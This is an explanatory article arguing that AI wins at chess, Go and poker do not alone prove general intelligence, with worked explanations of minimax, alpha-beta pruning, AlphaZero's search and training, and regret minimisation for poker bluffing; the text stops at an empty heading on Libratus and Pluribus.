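# Why mastery of chess, Go and poker does not by itself show that AI is smarter than people

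## The argument from game victories to general intelligence

Computer programs now play chess, Go and poker better than any person. A program first won a match against a reigning world chess champion in 1997, and programs beat leading professionals at Go in 2016 and at poker in 2017. The results drew attention far outside the games because people have long treated skill at them as the mark of a powerful mind. Many concluded that a machine that beats the cleverest players must be cleverer than they are. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, recalls that after the victory at Go, audiences wanted researchers to tell them whether computers "finally had become intelligent".

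The claim concerns general intelligence, meaning the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, including unfamiliar ones. This ability is always a matter of degree. A narrow system is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. Nobody doubts that a narrow system can beat people at its own task, but people disagree about how much else such a victory shows.

### The matches

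In May 1997, Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion since 1985, lost a six-game match in New York to Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer, by 3½ points to 2½. He had beaten an earlier version the year before, but this time he won one game, lost two and drew three. Weber (1997), in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*, describes Kasparov losing his composure. He resigned the second game in a position that turned out to be a draw, and gave up the last one after 19 moves. Lev Alburt, a former United States champion, said at the time that a hundred grandmasters could beat Deep Blue. Doubt was fair in 1997, because six games against one demoralised opponent are thin evidence of reliable superiority, but later results removed it. Programs on ordinary desktop computers won decisive matches in 2005 and 2006, the second against Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, and today a program on a phone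 can beat the strongest players alive.

Go is an East Asian board game in which two players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played Lee Sedol of South Korea in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won by four games to one. In *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), calls Lee the best player of the preceding decade. AlphaGo won the first three games. Lee won the fourth after a brilliant 78th move, which AlphaGo answered with a mistake. According to Plaat, experts in computer games had expected play at this level to take at least another ten years. In 2017, AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, a leading Chinese player.

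In poker, players hold private cards, and the luck of the deal can hide a difference in skill for thousands of hands. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, therefore played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 20 days in January 2017 against four professionals: Dong Kim, Jimmy Chou, Daniel McAulay and Jason Les. It finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead of the four combined, a margin that its developers judged too large for luck, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

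Most poker games have more than two players, and in 2019 a successor called Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) describes two experiments. In one, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, who both hold major titles, each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of the program. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reports that Pluribus won 0.048 big blinds per hand against the groups of five. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand, so Pluribus won nearly five big blinds per hundred hands, a very high rate among professionals.

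### Ratings, training methods and kinds of system

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a number that the physicist Arpad Elo devised and that comes entirely from results. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, the formula for A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the game, A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is A's actual score, $E_A$ is the expected score and $K$ is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. On Plaat's rough scale, a beginner starts at around 800, a middling player has about 1600 and a professional about 2400. By the formula for $E_A$, the professional should score 99 points in 100 games against the middling player. A rating is meaningful only relative to the ratings of other players of the same game. However high a program's chess rating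 climbs, it does not show how well the program would play Go, let alone run a shop.

Several of the winning programs learned their game instead of following rules of thumb from human experts. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training changes them slightly with each example until the outputs are good. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment that returns a new situation and a reward after each action, and the program learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. In self-play, the program improves by playing against copies of itself. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that Pluribus began by playing at random and developed the core of its strategy through self-play, without data from human games.

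A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text and accepts many kinds of task in words, from drafting a letter to finding a fault in a piece of software. Deep Blue, AlphaGo and the two poker programs were not language models. These are all separate systems, but newspapers call them all "AI", so a reader may think that one system first beat Kasparov, then took up Go and now answers questions. Deep Blue is at the narrow end of the scale, and a modern language model is much further toward the general end.

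### Why the inference once looked sound

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. This was reasonable, because chess has too many possibilities for a machine to examine them all. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, and the game has something like 10<sup>47</sup> possible positions. Strong human players consider only a handful of promising moves. If a machine had to do the same, it would need judgement about what matters, and that kind of judgement should be useful for much besides chess.

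Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In February 1996, just after Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue, Simon explained his error in a New York Times report, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He said he had not understood that brute-force calculation, more than selectivity, would bring machines level with people. This admission matters more than the missed date because chess had seemed to reveal so much about the mind on the assumption that there was only one way to play it well, and brute-force calculation turned out to be another.

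Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had turned the same expectation into a testable prediction. Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Hofstadter, in his 1979 book, guessed that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. Hofstadter thought that programs able to do so might come, but that they would have general intelligence and moods like a person's. Such a program might decline a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry.

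When Davis, a computer scientist, was writing, Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov but could already beat almost everyone else, and he considered the prediction thoroughly disproved. Deep Blue rested on "the narrowest possible principles", could not learn, and could not have answered the question "What is checkmate?". Hofstadter had come to much the same view by then. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times in the 1996 report. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, since a machine can play chess without deep thinking, just as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings.

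Davis did think Hofstadter was right about a larger point, that the power of abstraction separates a broad mind from a narrow program. He saw that power in Kasparov's 1996 win, when Kasparov asked what kind of opponent he faced and steered toward its weaknesses. Kasparov lost the rematch a year later. In Weber's account, he either could not find the machine's weaknesses or could not exploit them. The ability to abstract may well be as important as Davis believed, but a narrow program can beat a player who has it.

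### The argument in steps

Let G be a game such as chess, Go or poker. The inference from winning to being smarter then has four premises:

1. The program beats the best people at G.
2. In people, excelling at G takes general intelligence.
3. Whatever excels at G therefore has general intelligence.
4. Whatever excels more at G has more of it.

Conclusion: the program is generally smarter than people.

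There is now little reason to dispute that programs beat the best people at chess, Go and poker. The claim that skill at these games shows intelligence in people is weaker than it looks. Plaat writes that playing Go well requires "years of training and a considerable amount of intelligence", so training also explains part of the skill. Researchers would have to measure how closely skill at a game follows intelligence, and the answer could differ from game to game. It is plausible that strong players tend to be bright, but even if they are, it does not follow that programs that beat them are smarter than people.

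The main problem is the step from premise 2 to premise 3. Premise 2 is about people, while premise 3 is about anything that plays the game, and the word "therefore" makes this change easy to miss. Something true of every human champion may not be true of a non-human one, just as every person who can multiply ten-digit numbers in a second has a remarkable mind but a pocket calculator does not. Plaat suggests that we miss the change because, when a device does something that would require a person to be incredibly smart, we assume the device is smart and expect it to do as well at other tasks, as a person would.

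John Searle, a philosopher who argued against the possibility of mechanical thought, told the New York Times in 1996 that a computer that beats us at chess is no more important than a calculator that beats us at adding. One reason he gave was that chess is mathematically trivial, because both players can see everything and each position has a best move. That also applies to Go, but not to poker, where players hide their cards and bluff. His other reason was that human intelligence requires consciousness, and Deep Blue does not worry about its next move. This may be true but irrelevant, since a system could reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments whether or not it felt anything.

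Others thought that Searle and Hofstadter conceded too little to the machine. Simon was willing to call what Deep Blue did thinking, because it discarded useless possibilities as well as calculating at enormous speed. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997) used Hofstadter's image to argue the opposite, that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because its wings do not flap. But he judged Deep Blue only a "little bit" intelligent, with tremendous knowledge of an extremely narrow area. This does not support premise 3, which requires general intelligence. One can agree with McDermott that the machine thinks and still agree with Hofstadter that little follows from its winning.

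Intermediate claims are also common. After the Libratus match, Carnegie Mellon University quoted Tuomas Sandholm, one of the program's two developers, as saying that the best AI had surpassed the best humans at "strategic reasoning with imperfect information". That ability is much narrower than general intelligence but much broader than two-player hold'em, which is what the match tested. Negotiation and military planning also involve hidden information, and 120,000 hands of poker cannot by themselves establish how well a program would do at either.

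Premise 4 fails even for someone who accepts premise 3. Deep Blue is far stronger than Lee Sedol at chess, so premise 4 implies that it has more general intelligence than he does. But Lee is a Go champion and Deep Blue cannot play Go, so premise 4 also implies the reverse. A defender could avoid this contradiction by choosing one game as the real measure of intelligence, or by averaging over many games, but then a victory at just any single game would no longer show which player is more intelligent. Premise 4 also implies that a chess program gains general intelligence when a faster computer makes it stronger at chess, as usually happens. It would be strange if the new computer had also made the program better at tasks it cannot even attempt.

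### A failed argument and a false conclusion

Rejecting this argument does not show that AI is less intelligent than people. It means that the claim that AI is smarter needs other evidence. Similarly, a neighbour's French car is a poor reason to conclude that she speaks French, but she may still speak it very well.

In late 2026 there is plenty of evidence about AI's general intelligence besides games. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, points to AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and to a version of DeepMind's Gemini model that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Language models now also complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. These results are much more direct evidence of general intelligence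 than a chess match is, but some are more direct than others. Hassabis calls his company's scientific models "highly specialized", while one language model can take on both the software and the mathematics.

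## How programs win at chess and Go

Simon expected that a machine would have to play chess as people do, by considering only a few promising moves. Programs have since won in other ways, all of which depend on a feature that chess and Go share.

### Perfect information and the value of a position

Chess and Go are games of perfect information, meaning every player can see the whole state of the game and all past moves. Neither game has dice or hidden cards, so programs can use methods that would not work unchanged at poker.

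In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a paper on chess that contains what most historians regard as the first formal theorem about games. He mainly wanted to know how long a player in a winning position needs to force the win, and he argued that it never takes more moves than there are possible positions. The Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár closed a gap in this proof some fifteen years later. Textbooks usually credit Zermelo with showing that perfect play by both sides in chess always leads to the same result, whether a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, but this was only a minor part of his paper (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997, *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*). Kalmár stated plainly that every position is a win for one player, a win for the other, or a draw. Amir and Evstigneev (2017), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, extend the result to all two-player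 games of this kind with alternating moves and a finite number of stages. Chess and Go both qualify if the rules stop a game from going on for ever.

Zermelo's result is easiest to understand by working backwards from the end of the game, although Zermelo did not prove it that way. The rules fix the value of every position in which the game is over. One move earlier, the player to move can choose among positions with known values and will take the best, so that position has a definite value too. Repeating this step gives a value to the starting position. The argument proves that this value exists but gives no practical way to find it. Chess players generally believe that the starting position is a draw.

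### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Minimax is the same backward reasoning over a limited number of moves. Suppose White can play A, B or C, and Black has three replies to each. The table gives a score for each resulting position from White's point of view, so White wants a high score and Black a low one.

| White's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Value of White's move |
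|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Black will answer each move with the reply that leaves the lowest score. White should therefore choose the move whose lowest score is highest:

$$\max(\min(3,5,4),\ \min(2,9,-1),\ \min(6,4,7)) = \max(3,-1,4) = 4$$

White plays C. Move B could lead to a 9, the best score in the table, but only if Black made a mistake.

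A program can find this answer without looking at all nine positions. If it reads the table row by row, it learns from the top row that A is worth 3. Black's first reply to B leaves a score of 2, so B is worth at most 2 and cannot be better than A. The program can drop B without checking the 9 or the −1. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the final choice.

The program examines seven positions when it takes the moves in this order. If it had started with C, it would have needed only five: three to establish that C is worth 4, and one each to rule out A and B. Chess programs therefore do a lot of work to estimate which moves are best to examine first. Let $b$ be the number of legal moves in each position and $d$ the number of moves the program looks ahead, counting each player's turn separately. A full search examines $b^d$ final positions. Alpha-beta examines only $2b^{d/2}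 - 1$ if $d$ is even and the moves are in the best possible order, which gives five for the table above.

No computer can search chess to the end. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and about 80 moves per game, while Go has about 250 and 150. That makes roughly 10<sup>123</sup> possible sequences of moves in chess and 10<sup>360</sup> in Go. Perfect pruning would cut the number for chess to about 10<sup>62</sup>, but a machine examining a billion positions per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10<sup>27</sup>.

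The program therefore has to stop after some number of moves and estimate who is ahead, using a formula called an evaluation function. Chess programs traditionally used a weighted sum of features such as the pieces each side has left, the safety of the kings and the arrangement of the pawns. For example, a program might count a knight as 3, a pawn as 1 and an exposed king as −0.5. If White is a knight up but two pawns down and has an exposed king, the evaluation is 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 in White's favour.

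Such a sum can be badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after White's queen has taken a pawn, White seems to be a pawn up, even if Black is about to take the queen. Stockfish, a leading chess program, dealt with this by extending its search through any unresolved captures before evaluating a position, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

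### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, an IBM computer, ran this kind of search on 30 processors and 480 chips designed solely for chess, according to its builders (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, *Deep Blue*, 2001). One processor searched the first few moves and shared out the positions among the others, which searched a few moves further and left the last four or five to the chips. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, the whole machine averaged 126 million positions per second, and it reached a sustained peak of 330 million. In three minutes it could search all lines of play to an average depth of about 12 moves, six for each side.

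"Brute force" is only a partly fair description of Deep Blue. Deep Thought, an earlier machine from the same team, had lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked much further ahead. The team concluded that strong players can calculate deeper than any machine that searches all lines equally far, so they made Deep Blue search further along forcing lines, in which one side has only one or two reasonable replies. This typically reduced the depth to which it could search all lines by two moves, but it let the machine follow some lines much further. In tests on two positions from the 1997 match, a smaller version followed some lines for an estimated 40 moves.

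Deep Blue's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns, each with its own value. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square. Others were subtler, such as a rook behind one of its own pawns. The pawn normally blocks the rook, but a pawn that can capture an enemy pawn may soon move out of the way, so in that case Deep Blue gave the rook about half the credit it would get on an open file. Campbell and his colleagues considered this detail critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

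Most of this knowledge came from people. The team designed and tuned the large majority of the patterns by hand, and used automatic tools in only two cases. After losing to Kasparov in 1996, they judged the search good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation function. They added patterns to correct faults seen in the Kasparov games and in practice games against Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster. Benjamin and three other grandmasters also prepared about 4,000 opening positions by hand. Deep Blue also favoured moves that had done well in a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. It had exact results for every position with five or fewer pieces, the kind of value Zermelo's theorem guarantees, but these made little difference in the match.

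### From Deep Blue to AlphaGo

The same approach worked poorly at Go. Go has far more legal moves than chess, and nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function for it. Counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead in chess, but in Go a large group of stones may be safe or lost depending on moves that haven't been played yet.

From 2006, Go programs improved with Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, a program played many fast, partly random games from it and averaged the results. Plaat writes that this upset researchers who were used to minimax. They thought a program had to try every move because a harmless-looking one might set up an attack many moves later, but programs using the new method deliberately skipped moves and still played Go much better. With it, programs reached the level of strong amateurs and stayed there for years.

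AlphaGo improved the search with neural networks. Silver, Huang and their colleagues first trained a network to predict the moves of expert players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, the network's top choice matched the expert's move 57% of the time. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training strengthened the choices that led to wins. Afterwards, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

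The team also trained a separate network to predict the winner from a position. When they trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results and did much worse on new games. They solved this by using 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, so that the network could not learn a game's result from one position and reuse it for the next.

Unexpectedly, the network that imitated people was better at suggesting moves for the search to examine, even though it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play had taught the stronger network to concentrate on a single best one. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. It ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, and examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue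 had against Kasparov.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a later program, AlphaGo Zero, that learned without human games. It began with random moves and used a single network both to suggest moves and to predict the result. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a separately trained network for each game.

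### One step of the search

AlphaZero's network takes a position $s$ and produces a probability $P(s,a)$ for each legal move $a$ and a number $v$ that estimates the result. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The probabilities help the program choose which moves to examine, and $v$ replaces a hand-written evaluation function.

The search consists of many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. For every move along the way, the program records $N(s,a)$, the number of simulations that have taken the move, and $Q(s,a)$, the average value of the positions they reached. At each point, the simulation takes the move with the highest total of

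$$Q(s,a) + k\,\frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

The fraction is a bonus for moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has not visited much. The factor $k$ is the same for all moves in a position. It grows slowly as the search goes on, but in this example it stays at 4.

| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 9 | 0.30 | 4 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
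| B | 0.4 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.32 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 4 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.00 |

The simulation takes move B because, although move A has the better average, B has had few visits for a move with such a high probability. Suppose the simulation reaches a poor position, which the network values at −0.35 for the player choosing the move. B's average falls to (4 × 0.25 − 0.35) / 5 = 0.13, and its bonus falls to 4 × 0.4 / 6 ≈ 0.27. Its new total is about 0.40, so the next simulation will take A. Move C will get few visits unless A and B come to look much worse. When the simulations are over, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

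This search averages the values in each branch, whereas minimax takes the value of the best line. According to the 2017 paper on AlphaZero, averaging suits neural networks because their errors tend to cancel out over many positions. A network sometimes makes large errors, and minimax can carry the largest of them straight to the final choice, because a position that the network greatly overrates looks like the best available.

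### How self-play trains the network

During training, AlphaZero plays both sides of each game and runs 800 simulations before every move. Suppose that 500 of them go to move A, 250 to B and 50 to C. The search then recommends the three moves in the proportions 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625, while the network had started with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The program saves the position and the search's proportions, written $\pi$, and once the game is over it adds the result $z$. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

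$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the list of the network's move probabilities. The term $(z-v)^2$ is the squared error in the predicted result, so if the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the term is 0.8² = 0.64. The term $-\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}$ is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's proportions, and $c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ discourages parameter values far from zero.

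The method works because a search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training teaches the network to give roughly the search's answer immediately, and the next search starts from that better guess. At first the network's outputs are random, and the only reliable information comes from the ends of games, where the rules determine who has won. Over millions of games, the network learns to recognise positions that lead to those endings, then earlier positions that lead to those. This resembles the backward reasoning behind Zermelo's result, but it produces estimates instead of exact values.

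The ratings of AlphaGo Zero show how much the network and the search each contribute. After 40 days of training and 29 million games, a larger version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. The network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. By the Elo formula, it would score about one point in 210,000 games against the full program. But its rating was only slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui with search. The network therefore has much of the program's skill even without search.

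AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, according to the 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the final account of the project by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, gives training times of about 9 hours for chess and 13 days for Go. Training was this fast because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated games at the same time, while 16 newer chips trained the network. On a single chip, generating the chess games alone would have taken about five years.

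In the final tests, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 computer championship. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won more games than it lost when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 60 million, but this ratio understates how much computing it did, because evaluating a position with a large neural network takes far more calculation than adding up hand-written features. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, and since 2020 it has combined it with a small neural network for evaluating positions.

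### How strong players choose a move

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how chess players of different strengths think about a position. He found no large differences between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. Even grandmasters seldom examined more than 100 continuations before choosing a move. But the masters quickly thought of good moves, while weaker players spent a long time analyzing bad ones.

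*The Cognitive Psychology of Chess* mentions an objection by the psychologist Dennis Holding that de Groot's experiment was too crude to detect differences in how strong and weak players search. It also describes 1990 work by Pertti Saariluoma, who found that masters examined an average of 52 positions in tactical situations, while international masters and grandmasters examined only 23. If that is right, the best players sometimes search less than players just below them. Computers examine far more positions than either group.

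De Groot also found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after looking at it for five seconds. Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner in *Perception in Chess* (1973). On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master put about 16 pieces in the right places after one look, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

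Chase and Simon concluded that experienced players see familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remember each group as a single item, so the master did not simply have a better memory. They supported this by timing the players as they put the pieces back. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to belong to the same group, and longer pauses marked the start of a new one. In another test, on nine positions from master games, the master recognised four of the games but recalled those positions hardly better than the other five, 83% against 79%. This suggests that the groups mattered more than having seen the whole position before.

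Three players are a very small sample, and later research has changed some of the details. Gobet and Simon (1996) note that some researchers have found an advantage for skilled players even on random boards, given enough time to look. Other studies have found that masters' chunks can be much larger than Chase and Simon supposed. A common estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks, which take years of practice to learn.

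Silver and his colleagues call AlphaZero's selective search "arguably a more humanlike approach". The network uses probabilities to identify promising moves before any calculation, much as a master does. AlphaZero also discovered the most common human chess openings without seeing any human games. But it examines nearly 11 million positions in three minutes, compared with a grandmaster's hundred or so continuations. By that rough measure, AlphaZero is much closer to Stockfish than to a person.

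Programs can also learn skills in a different order from people. Go players learn early to read a ladder, a simple chase that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders surprisingly late in its training. Silver and colleagues also compared its network with one trained on human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught one won more games, so playing better did not mean playing more like a person. Whether any of these programs understands the game is a separate question. A grandmaster, Deep Blue and AlphaZero could all choose the same strong move after looking at a few dozen, several billion and several million positions respectively, so we cannot tell from the move alone what kind of process produced it.

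## Hidden information and closed rules

The search methods that won at chess and Go need a position that both players can see. But machines can also win when information is hidden. Libratus beat four professionals at two-player poker less than a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. This is evidence against the idea that machines win at games because everything is visible and a fast enough calculator can work out what to do. John Searle's dismissal of chess in 1996 rested partly on that idea. If it were right, poker should have been much harder for machines, because success at poker seems to depend on judging what someone else is hiding.

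### How hidden cards change the problem

Poker is a game of imperfect information, meaning that some players cannot see part of the state. Game theorists group all the states that a player cannot tell apart into an information set. Suppose a player holds two kings and faces one opponent before any shared cards appear. The opponent could have any of 1,225 pairs of cards, and the player has to choose the same action, or the same mixture of actions, against all of them.

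The kind of search that chess programs use fails when information is hidden, because it relies on each position having a value of its own. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first but keeps the choice secret until the other has chosen. If the program treats the second player as equally likely to pick rock, paper or scissors, all three choices are worth zero to the first player, so the search gives the program no reason to avoid always playing rock. But an opponent who noticed would switch to paper and win every time. The value of playing rock depends on how often the player does it. Chess doesn't have this problem, since a strong move stays strong even if the opponent knows it is coming.

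For the same reason, a poker program cannot decide how to play its strong hands without also deciding how to play its weak ones. If it bets only with the best possible hand, opponents will learn to fold whenever it bets, and its best hands will earn very little. It has to make the same bet with some bad hands too.

### Bluffing as arithmetic

In *The Endgame in Poker*, Ferguson and Ferguson calculate exactly how often a player should bluff in a simple case. (One of them is the Chris Ferguson who played against Pluribus.) The pot holds 100 chips, half from each of two players. One player, the bettor, draws a card that makes the hand either a certain winner or worthless, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can check or bet 100. If the bettor checks, the stronger hand takes the pot. If the bettor bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in another 100, and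 then the stronger hand takes everything.

An opponent who calls risks 100 chips to win 200, the pot plus the bet. If a fraction $f$ of all bets are bluffs, calling gains on average

$$200f - 100(1-f) = 300f - 100$$

compared with folding. This is zero when $f$ is one third. If the bettor bluffs less than that, the opponent should always fold, and if the bettor bluffs more, the opponent should always call. At exactly one third, the opponent gains nothing by doing either more often.

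Now take the bettor's side. With a worthless hand, a bluff wins the 100 chips in the pot if the opponent folds and loses 100 if the opponent calls. If the opponent calls with probability $c$, the bluff gains

$$100(1-c) - 100c = 100 - 200c$$

compared with checking, which is zero when $c$ is one half. So one third of the bets should be bluffs, and the opponent should call half the time. Ferguson and Ferguson call the reasoning the indifference principle: each player chooses the mixture that leaves the other with nothing to gain by switching.

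These figures hold if the bettor has the winning hand less than two thirds of the time. Beyond that point, even a bettor who bluffs with every worthless hand is bluffing in no more than a third of all bets, so the opponent should fold. The bettor also has to adjust the number of bluffs to the number of winning hands. According to *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, a player who seems to have the winning hand a quarter of the time should bluff with probability one sixth when holding a bad hand, and the opponent should still call half the time.

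Suppose the bettor has the winning hand half the time. In 100 deals, the bettor then makes 50 honest bets and 25 bluffs, and checks the other 25 hands. The table gives the bettor's average winnings per hand, after subtracting the bettor's own chips, for this strategy and two cruder ones.

| Bettor's strategy | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | 0 | 50 |
| Bluff with every worthless hand | 50 | 0 |
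| Bluff with half of the worthless hands | 25 | 25 |

A bettor who never bluffs, or always does, might win 50 chips a hand, but an opponent who noticed the habit could reduce that to zero. Bluffing with half of the worthless hands earns 25 chips a hand whatever the opponent does. To do this, the bettor needs to know only the size of the pot, the size of the bet and the chance of a winning hand, and doesn't need to understand the opponent's character.

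Human poker has a psychological side, which includes "tells", the hesitations and mannerisms through which players unknowingly reveal information. Ferguson and Ferguson mention tells but leave them out of their model. A machine can still bluff very well without giving or reading them.

### Learning from regret

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, far too many to solve by hand like this. Programs approximate the answer with a method based on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by choosing a different action. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains the idea with rock-paper-scissors, played for a dollar a game.

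A player loses a dollar with rock against paper. Paper would have tied, which is one dollar better, and scissors would have won, which is two dollars better. In the next game the player loses again, with scissors against rock.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from the game lost with rock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Regret from the game lost with scissors | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
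| Probability in the next game | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |

Under the regret matching rule, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, ignoring any totals below zero. The probabilities can change sharply from game to game, and an opponent who knew the method could calculate and exploit them. The average of all the strategies used so far is much steadier. If both players follow the rule in a two-player zero-sum game, where each player's gain is the other's loss, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. In the bluffing example, a third of the bets are bluffs and the opponent calls half of the bets.

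Poker involves a series of decisions, so it needs a more elaborate method. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced counterfactual regret minimisation in 2007. The program keeps a separate record of regret for every action in every information set, and improves the record by playing against itself:

1. Both copies start by choosing at random.
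2. The program plays a hand and picks one copy to update.
3. At each of that copy's decisions, the program works out what every available action would earn on average if both copies then went on playing as they do now.
4. It subtracts the average earnings of the copy's current mixture of actions, and adds the difference to each action's regret.
5. The copy's new probabilities are proportional to its positive regrets.
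6. The copies swap roles and the program repeats the process, millions or billions of times. The average strategy is the final product.

For an information set $I$ and an action $a$, the average regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R^T(I,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi^t_{-i}(I)\,\bigl(u^t(I,a) - u^t(I)\bigr)$$

Here $u^t(I,a)$ is what action $a$ would earn in round $t$, and $u^t(I)$ is what the current mixture earns. The weight $\pi^t_{-i}(I)$ is the probability that the cards and the other player's choices would lead to this information set if the player were trying to reach it, an assumption that makes the regret counterfactual.

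In the bluffing example, suppose the bettor bluffs with half of the worthless hands and the opponent calls 40% of bets. A bluff earns 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 150 = −30 chips, while checking earns −50, so the mixture earns −40. Bluffing has a regret of 10 and checking a regret of −10. Half of the deals produce a worthless hand, so the program multiplies these by 0.5 and records 5 and −5. The bettor then bluffs more, which makes calling more profitable, so the opponent's regrets lead to more calling. If the opponent calls 60% of the time, a bluff earns −70 and checking becomes the better choice. The two strategies keep shifting around the equilibrium, and their averages approach it.

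Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. A program can therefore lower the total by reducing each one separately. They also showed that the guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Their program ran two billion rounds of a simplified version of poker with fixed bet sizes in under 14 days on four processors. In that version, a perfect opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against it, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths.

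### How Libratus and Pluribus used the method

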